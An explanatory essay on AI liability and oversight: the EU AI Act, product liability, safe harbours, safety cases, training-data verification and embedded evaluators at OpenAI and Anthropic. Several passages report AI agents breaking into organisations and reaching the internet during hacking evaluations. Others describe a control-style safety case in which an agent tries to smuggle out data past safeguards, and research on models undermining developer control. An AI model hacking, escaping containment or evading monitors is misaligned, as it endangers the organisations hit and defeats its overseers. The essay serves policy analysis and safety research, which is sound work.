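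OpenAI believes that the new monitoring would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be right, but the company judged its own system after it knew what to look for. METR didn't examine the planned changes, which were outside the agreed scope. It refused payment but accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the research. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report. METR disclosed that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had affected some drafting decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants later investigations to cover whether a developer's planned remedies would address the causes.

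Other developers have had similar incidents. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during evaluations, in incidents dating back to April. Anthropic had misconfigured those evaluations, so its intended procedure may have been adequate if its staff had carried it out. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters.

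### Compliant systems that are still dangerous

Article 82 of the EU AI Act deals with a system that passes every legal requirement and turns out to be dangerous. It works as follows:

1. A national market surveillance authority evaluates a high-risk AI system and finds that it complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest.
2. The authority requires the provider, or another responsible firm, to remove the risk, and may set a deadline.
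3. The provider has to correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, not just the ones in that country.
4. The authority informs the Commission and the other member states. The Commission consults them and the firms concerned, and decides whether the measure was justified.

Suppose a company sells software that scores recorded job interviews. It followed the harmonised standards, and its error rates are the same for men and women. An authority then finds that the software gives low scores to people who stammer, a group that nobody thought to test. The company can't defend itself by saying it followed the process, because Article 82 of the EU AI Act applies specifically to systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk.

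Article 82 is well suited to cases where the requirements were wrong or a system's use changes later, but it has limits. The Act borrows its idea of risk from EU product law, where the test is whether the danger exceeds what is "reasonable and acceptable", so the authority has to make the judgement that the Act left to the provider. The authority also has to know about the problem, and job applicants who stammer may not realise that software scored them. Article 82 doesn't provide compensation, and where product laws, such as those on medical devices, have equivalent procedures, those apply instead.

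### Compliance and the new Product Liability Directive

Compensation in the EU depends partly on Directive 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive. It covers products that firms put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless.

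A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court has to consider all the circumstances, including the product's foreseeable uses, its ability to keep learning and the relevant safety requirements. The effect of compliance is therefore lopsided:

- If the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, the court presumes that it was defective, and the maker has to rebut the presumption.
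- If the product met every requirement, the court takes that into account and can still find it defective.

The maker has a narrow defence if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. A company that followed a voluntary standard, or chose its own pass mark, can hardly claim that the law forced it to build the product that way. Another defence, which member states can restrict, covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time.

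Under these rules, the court can order the triage company to disclose its test results and override logs once the widow of the man in the waiting room has presented a plausible case. If the company never tested the model on patients with torn aortas, its quality records may be her best evidence. If it tested thoroughly and the model missed one such case in 10,000, the court would have to decide what patients are entitled to expect, perhaps by comparing the model with an experienced nurse. If a software update caused the error, the company can't avoid liability by arguing that the first version was safe, because it controlled the update.

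The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover a job applicant's lost salary. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on other law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to help people sue over careless use of AI, but withdrew it in 2025. National courts decide those cases under national negligence rules.

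### Safe harbours in the United States

A safe harbour protects a firm from some legal consequence if the firm meets stated conditions. Ohio created an influential one for cybersecurity in 2018. When hackers steal customers' data from a business and the customers sue, the business has a defence if its written security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Connecticut followed in 2021 with a weaker version that protects firms from punitive damages but leaves them liable for the actual loss.

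Some states have applied the idea to AI. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses, such as developing AI with the intention of inciting people to harm themselves. A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation, for instance by red-teaming or through an internal review while substantially following NIST's risk management framework. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, as enacted, offered a defence to companies that found and corrected a violation while following NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Legislators postponed that Act in 2025, before it took effect.

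The Texas and Colorado defences apply to lawsuits by each state's attorney general under those Acts. Ohio's defence is broader because it applies to lawsuits by people whose data hackers stole. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois contain no such defence, so a developer that follows its safety framework perfectly can still lose a negligence case.

Unless a statute says otherwise, American courts generally treat compliance as evidence of safety but not as proof. In a 1932 case about tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm, Judge Learned Hand held the owners responsible for not carrying radios, although few in the trade did, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A jury could likewise hold an AI developer responsible for skipping a safety test that no developer runs.

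Government approval of a medical device can block lawsuits, depending on the type of review. The Supreme Court held in 2008 that patients generally can't use state law to challenge the safety of a device that went through the FDA's full premarket approval. In 1996 it had allowed such claims against a device that the FDA had cleared as substantially equivalent to an older one. The Court noted in the 1996 case that a full review took the FDA about 1,200 hours and the simpler one about 20.

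### Should following the process limit liability?

The first argument for safe harbours is that they are fair to the firm. If a regulator approved a plan and the firm carried it out, a jury that imposes damages is overruling the regulator in hindsight. Different juries may also make incompatible demands, and legal risk can keep useful products off the market. A triage model that halves the number of missed emergencies would still miss some, and its maker could be sued for each of those but would not be paid for the deaths it prevented.

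Safe harbours can also encourage firms to adopt good practices that no law requires. A small company that would otherwise ignore NIST's framework has a reason to follow it. Protecting firms that look for problems in their own systems, as Texas does, reduces their incentive to avoid looking.

The main argument against a complete defence is that it removes any reason to do more than the process requires. Suppose an extra check would cost the triage company $40,000 a year and reduce the annual chance of a wrongful death from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. If each death costs the company $2 million in damages, the check saves it $60,000 a year on average, so the company buys it. If following its plan protects it from all damages and the plan doesn't mention the check, the company has no financial reason to buy it, and patients bear the extra risk.

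This matters most when the firm knows more than the regulator, which is the usual reason for management-based regulation. Boeing knew about its test pilot's ten-second reaction time. If the FAA's certificate had protected Boeing from the families' claims, it would have had even less reason to question the "major" hazard rating. In fact, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of the Ethiopian crash victims.

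A defence also depends on reliable evidence that the firm qualifies for it. PIP had a certified quality system until the year the fraud came to light. A court would have rejected its defence after learning about the silicone, but victims would first have had to discover the fraud. Protecting any frontier developer that follows its own framework would also reward those that promised the least.

Supporters of safe harbours can fairly reply that liability is a weak incentive to reduce the largest risks, because a developer can't lose more than its assets. Controlling those risks therefore depends mainly on the regulator's minimum standards. That is a reason to make the standards strict, but not to release the developer from damages it could pay.

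The strength of the protection should depend on what the authority examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should give a company very little protection, because the auditor doesn't test the model. A specific update that the FDA approved in advance, along with its tests and pass marks, should give more, provided the company disclosed everything relevant it knew. Connecticut's approach is a reasonable compromise in other cases, since careful firms avoid punitive damages and victims still recover their losses.

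None of these rules helps a person injured by a rare failure that everyone had accepted. The United States addressed a similar problem for childhood vaccines in 1986. Vaccine makers pay a tax on each dose into a fund that compensates people with recognised injuries without requiring proof of fault. In return, the law restricts lawsuits against the makers. A fund for narrow medical AI could work in the same way, with a small charge for each patient assessed. A fund for general-purpose models would be much harder to design, because nobody can list the injuries in advance or estimate how often they will happen.

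## Safety cases and other ways to join process and outcome duties

Damages and compensation funds pay out only after a product has hurt people. To catch a bad process earlier, a regulator needs evidence beyond the firm's own plan and records. It can test the product against a limit, ask the firm to argue that the specific product is safe, or check whether the firm followed the process it described.

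### A limit on the result

The US meat rule of 1996 combined hazard plans with *E. coli* tests and limits on *Salmonella*. For raw ground beef, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS) set the *Salmonella* limit at 7.5 per cent of samples, its estimate of the national average. It took 53 samples in a series, allowed five positives, and suspended inspection only after a plant failed three series in a row. A plant whose true rate was 7.5 per cent had about an 80 per cent chance of passing each series, and so less than a 1 per cent chance of failing three in a row.

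Supreme Beef, a Texas company that ground beef, did much worse than that. FSIS found *Salmonella* in 47 per cent of its samples in the first series and 20.8 per cent in the second, although the company found it in 7.5 per cent of matching samples in the second series. When Supreme Beef was about to fail again, FSIS decided to withdraw its inspectors, without whom a plant can't legally sell meat. The company sued, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favour in December 2001.

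Judge Higginbotham (2001), in *Supreme Beef Processors, Inc. v. United States Department of Agriculture*, relied on the wording of the Federal Meat Inspection Act. The Act covers meat that a firm has prepared, packed or held in insanitary conditions that may have "rendered" it injurious to health. His reasoning went like this:

1. "Rendered" implies that the harmful change happens in the plant.
2. *Salmonella* can arrive with the raw meat. Supreme Beef blamed the beef trimmings it had bought, and the Department of Agriculture didn't dispute this.
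3. The department admitted that a failed test could indicate either poor controls in the plant or unusually contaminated supplies.
4. The limit therefore regulated what a plant bought, which this part of the Act doesn't allow.

The department argued that grinding in the plant spreads bacteria from infected meat to clean meat. But FSIS tested only the finished meat, so it couldn't show how much contamination the plant had added. Higginbotham also held that *Salmonella* alone doesn't make raw meat injurious, because ordinary cooking kills it.

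The ruling didn't forbid regulators from testing finished products. A test that compared incoming with outgoing meat would have avoided one of the court's objections, but it would have protected customers less. A plant would have passed even if 40 per cent of samples were contaminated both when it bought the meat and when it sold it.

CIDRAP News' *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reported that the USDA had lost the authority to shut down plants for exceeding its Salmonella limit. The department kept testing, and Food Engineering reported that two failed series of tests would still lead to an in-depth review of a plant's safety system. But to close the plant, the department now had to show that the system itself was flawed, and its inspectors had little training in judging hazard plans.

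An AI law could have the same problem. Suppose a law lets a regulator act only against dangers that a company creates while developing its product. A company that buys a general-purpose model, adapts it and sells it as a chemistry tutor could argue that the dangerous knowledge came with the model. Legislators can avoid this by applying the limit to the product as sold, wherever the danger came from.

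A legal limit on the result stops firms from choosing a lax pass mark. Neither the EU AI Act nor the American frontier laws prevents firms from doing so. But a limit works only for harms frequent enough to measure. FSIS could find *Salmonella* in a few dozen samples, whereas nobody can sample finished models to measure how often they cause catastrophes.

### Safety cases

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas leaked and exploded, and 167 people died. The platform had a permit system meant to prevent this mistake, but staff had not been following it properly. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, also criticised the government's inspections as superficial.

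British regulators already required safety reports from nuclear sites and large chemical plants. After Cullen's report, regulations in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to write a safety case and get the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, to accept it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Unlike a hazard plan, which describes what the firm will do, a safety case explains why the result will be safe enough.

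The US National Academies made a similar proposal for software in their 2007 report *Software for Dependable Systems*. They argued that a developer should state its claims about its software explicitly and provide evidence for them, because following a recommended process doesn't show that a program is dependable. They still thought a disciplined process was essential, because test results, for example, aren't evidence about the shipped version if the developer can't show that it's the version it tested.

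### A worked example

Engineers often set out a safety case as claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be false, evidence is a fact that supports it, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough. Suppose a company wants to release a chatbot and makes this overall claim: *Offering the model on our website won't appreciably help an untrained person to culture a dangerous pathogen.*

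The company argues that there are three ways to get such help from the model: asking for it, tricking the model into giving it, or stealing a copy and removing the safeguards. It then makes a smaller claim about each.

| Claim | Evidence | What a reviewer might ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses ordinary requests | It refused all 3,000 test requests | Were they all in English? |
| The company catches people who try to trick it | Two outside teams failed in 100 hours each, and the monitoring software caught 57 of 60 planted attempts | What happens when thousands of people try for months? |
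| Nobody can steal the model | A security firm tried to break in and failed | Could an employee copy it? |

The reviewer can also challenge the argument by pointing out a risk that the company's list left out. Someone could collect thousands of the chatbot's harmless answers about microbiology and use them to train another model that has no safeguards. The company's overall claim could therefore be false even if all three smaller claims are true.

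An auditor checks whether the promised tests took place, but a reviewer of the safety case has to ask whether 100 hours of testing is enough to support the claim. Safety cases therefore help when a firm follows a process built around the wrong requirement, as Boeing did with MCAS.

Small doubts add up, though. Suppose the reviewer is 95 per cent sure of each of the three smaller claims and certain that the list is complete. If the doubts are independent, the reviewer should be 0.95³, or about 86 per cent, sure of the overall claim. With twenty such claims, the figure would be about 36 per cent, so a long safety case can look thorough and still give little reason for confidence.

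### When the safety case is paperwork

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft in service for decades, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The most likely cause was escaped fuel touching a very hot air pipe. The aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that the people who had prepared the case assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the task as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems, the contractor that did most of the work, had left over 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, and having people who knew the equipment write them.

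A firm that has to argue that its product is safe will look for evidence that it is. Asking it to list the findings that would prove each claim false partly corrects for this. The company in the example could write that it will withdraw the model if anyone outside the company gets usable instructions from it. A reviewer with no stake in the release also helps, but only if the firm can't proceed without that reviewer's agreement.

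### Safety cases for AI

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has worked with outside researchers on what safety cases for frontier models could look like. Goemans and colleagues published a template in 2024 for arguing that a model can't give criminals meaningful help with hacking. The developer describes how an attack might happen, picks test tasks that represent its steps, and argues that a model that fails the tasks couldn't help with a real attack. This is the easiest kind of safety case to make, but developers become unable to make it as models improve. OpenAI could no longer make it for GPT-6 Astra, which the company rated "Critical" in cybersecurity.

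Korbak and colleagues sketched an alternative in 2025 for models that can do harm and might try to. Their example is an AI agent that works inside a company and could try to smuggle out confidential data. Testers make the agent try as hard as it can to steal the data while the company's safeguards are running. The developer then has to show that the testers brought out the agent's full ability to steal data, that the safeguards will work as well in real use as in the test, and that its estimate of the remaining risk is cautious.

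A safety case like this for OpenAI's hacking evaluations would have had to claim that the agents couldn't reach the internet or cooperate with each other. With that claim written down, it would have been obvious by 26 May, when agents reached the internet, that the argument for continuing had failed. But the staff who handled the alerts would have needed the argument in front of them, and Haddon-Cave found that nobody used the Nimrod's safety case that way.

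OpenAI has since moved in this direction. In August 2026 it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In September it called for requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a requirement would cover harm that occurs before release, which a safety case written for the launch comes too late to prevent.

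A safety case for training is harder to write than one for release, because the model keeps changing. The developer can test the environment that will contain next month's model, but not the model itself. A sensible safety case would divide the training run into stages and argue before each one that the safeguards would work even if the model became much more capable by the next check.

Offshore operators need a regulator to accept their safety cases, but no American law requires an AI company to get outside acceptance of its own. Voluntary reviews give some idea of what an outsider would find. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall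 risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish this, but METR had no power to make the company change anything.

### Checking the training record

Even a good reviewer usually has to trust the developer's account of how it made the model. If the chatbot company says it removed documents about pathogens from the training data, the reviewer might want proof.

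Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to provide it in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer saves copies of the model at intervals during training and records the data used between them. It gives the verifier cryptographic fingerprints of these files so that the developer can't alter them later. It also commits in advance to a random seed, the number that determines the random choices in training. If the seed fixes the order of the examples, the developer can't later replace the batch containing Alice's record with a convenient one, as in the forgery Thudi and colleagues described.

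The verifier can repeat some stretches of training and compare the results. It can also test the model on the reported data, because neural networks are, for a short time, unusually good at predicting text they have just seen. If the developer says it used certain documents in one stretch, but the model saved at the end of that stretch shows no such improvement on them, the developer probably used something else. In the experiments, these checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including all the known attacks on earlier schemes of this type.

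Sampling remains a weakness. Suppose a training run has 10,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 100 of them, chosen at random. If the developer cheated in 100 stretches, the verifier has about a 36 per cent chance of missing all of them. If it cheated in only ten, the chance of missing them all is about 90 per cent, and ten stretches could be enough to teach a model something dangerous.

Later work has tackled two practical problems. One is that chips calculate slightly differently, so a verifier has to allow some tolerance. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) had the developer calculate more precisely than necessary and record how it rounded borderline results. A verifier with another type of chip could then reproduce the model exactly, at least for a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

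The other problem is that a developer may not want to show anyone its data. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a cryptographic proof that lets a developer show it trained a model correctly on data it had committed to, without revealing the data. For a network of 10 million parameters, producing the proof took 15 minutes per training step. At that speed, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

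These methods could eventually show that the declared training matched the actual training. They would settle questions such as whether the developer had trained on an author's novel, if the verifier also checked that the model on sale was the one in the record. The safety case would still have to address whether the recorded training produced a safe model.

### Embedded evaluators

A perfect training record would not have revealed what went wrong at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, because much of it concerned how staff responded to alerts. Outsiders need access inside the company to see that. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in independent evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same with "employee-like access".

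The negotiations were difficult. On 22 September, OpenAI published the principles it wanted assessors to follow, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they were worried about trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that a METR team had started work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI named four assessors a month later in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

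The terms differ a lot:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size or length** | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| **Access** | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected internal tests and safety case documents |
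| **Limits** | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI pre-approves the staff they can talk to freely | OpenAI decides on each request for more access |
| **Publication** | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

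Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work that could support a safety case. Its team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their developers' control, whether tests can provoke this behavior, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If all four answers are reassuring, OpenAI will have outside evidence for a claim it would otherwise have to support on its own.

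METR's assessment of OpenAI will cover the company's largest reinforcement learning run, although Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. The fourth assessor, Goodfire, will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

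In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say that this falls far short of Altman's promise, partly because no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluations yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The critics are right about the promise, since Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. That access is still more than outside evaluators have generally had, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused.

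The restriction on staff contacts matters because employees often know which procedures nobody follows. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Staff may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI fired three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

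Giving evaluators full access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic was concerned that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, though METR could tell them what kinds of evidence were missing.

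That trust depends on who the evaluators are and who pays them. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. The two companies already had a joint business group, and some evaluators have published an open letter against such ties, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing and office facilities, but it still needs OpenAI's approval for each person it sends. Having the government assign one verifier for each type of risk, as ARI proposes, would solve more of this problem than any promise by the companies.

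While a model is still in training, embedded evaluators could discover that a company is not following its written procedures. But a few people can't watch everything. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers.

The evaluators also can't make a company act on what they find. Transluce can take a disagreement about its access or redactions to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI still decides whether to stop a training run. Governments have more power. In the week that OpenAI announced its assessors, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement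 with four firms*. Through the suit, the attorney general can ask a court to order OpenAI to hand over internal messages that its assessors aren't allowed to read.
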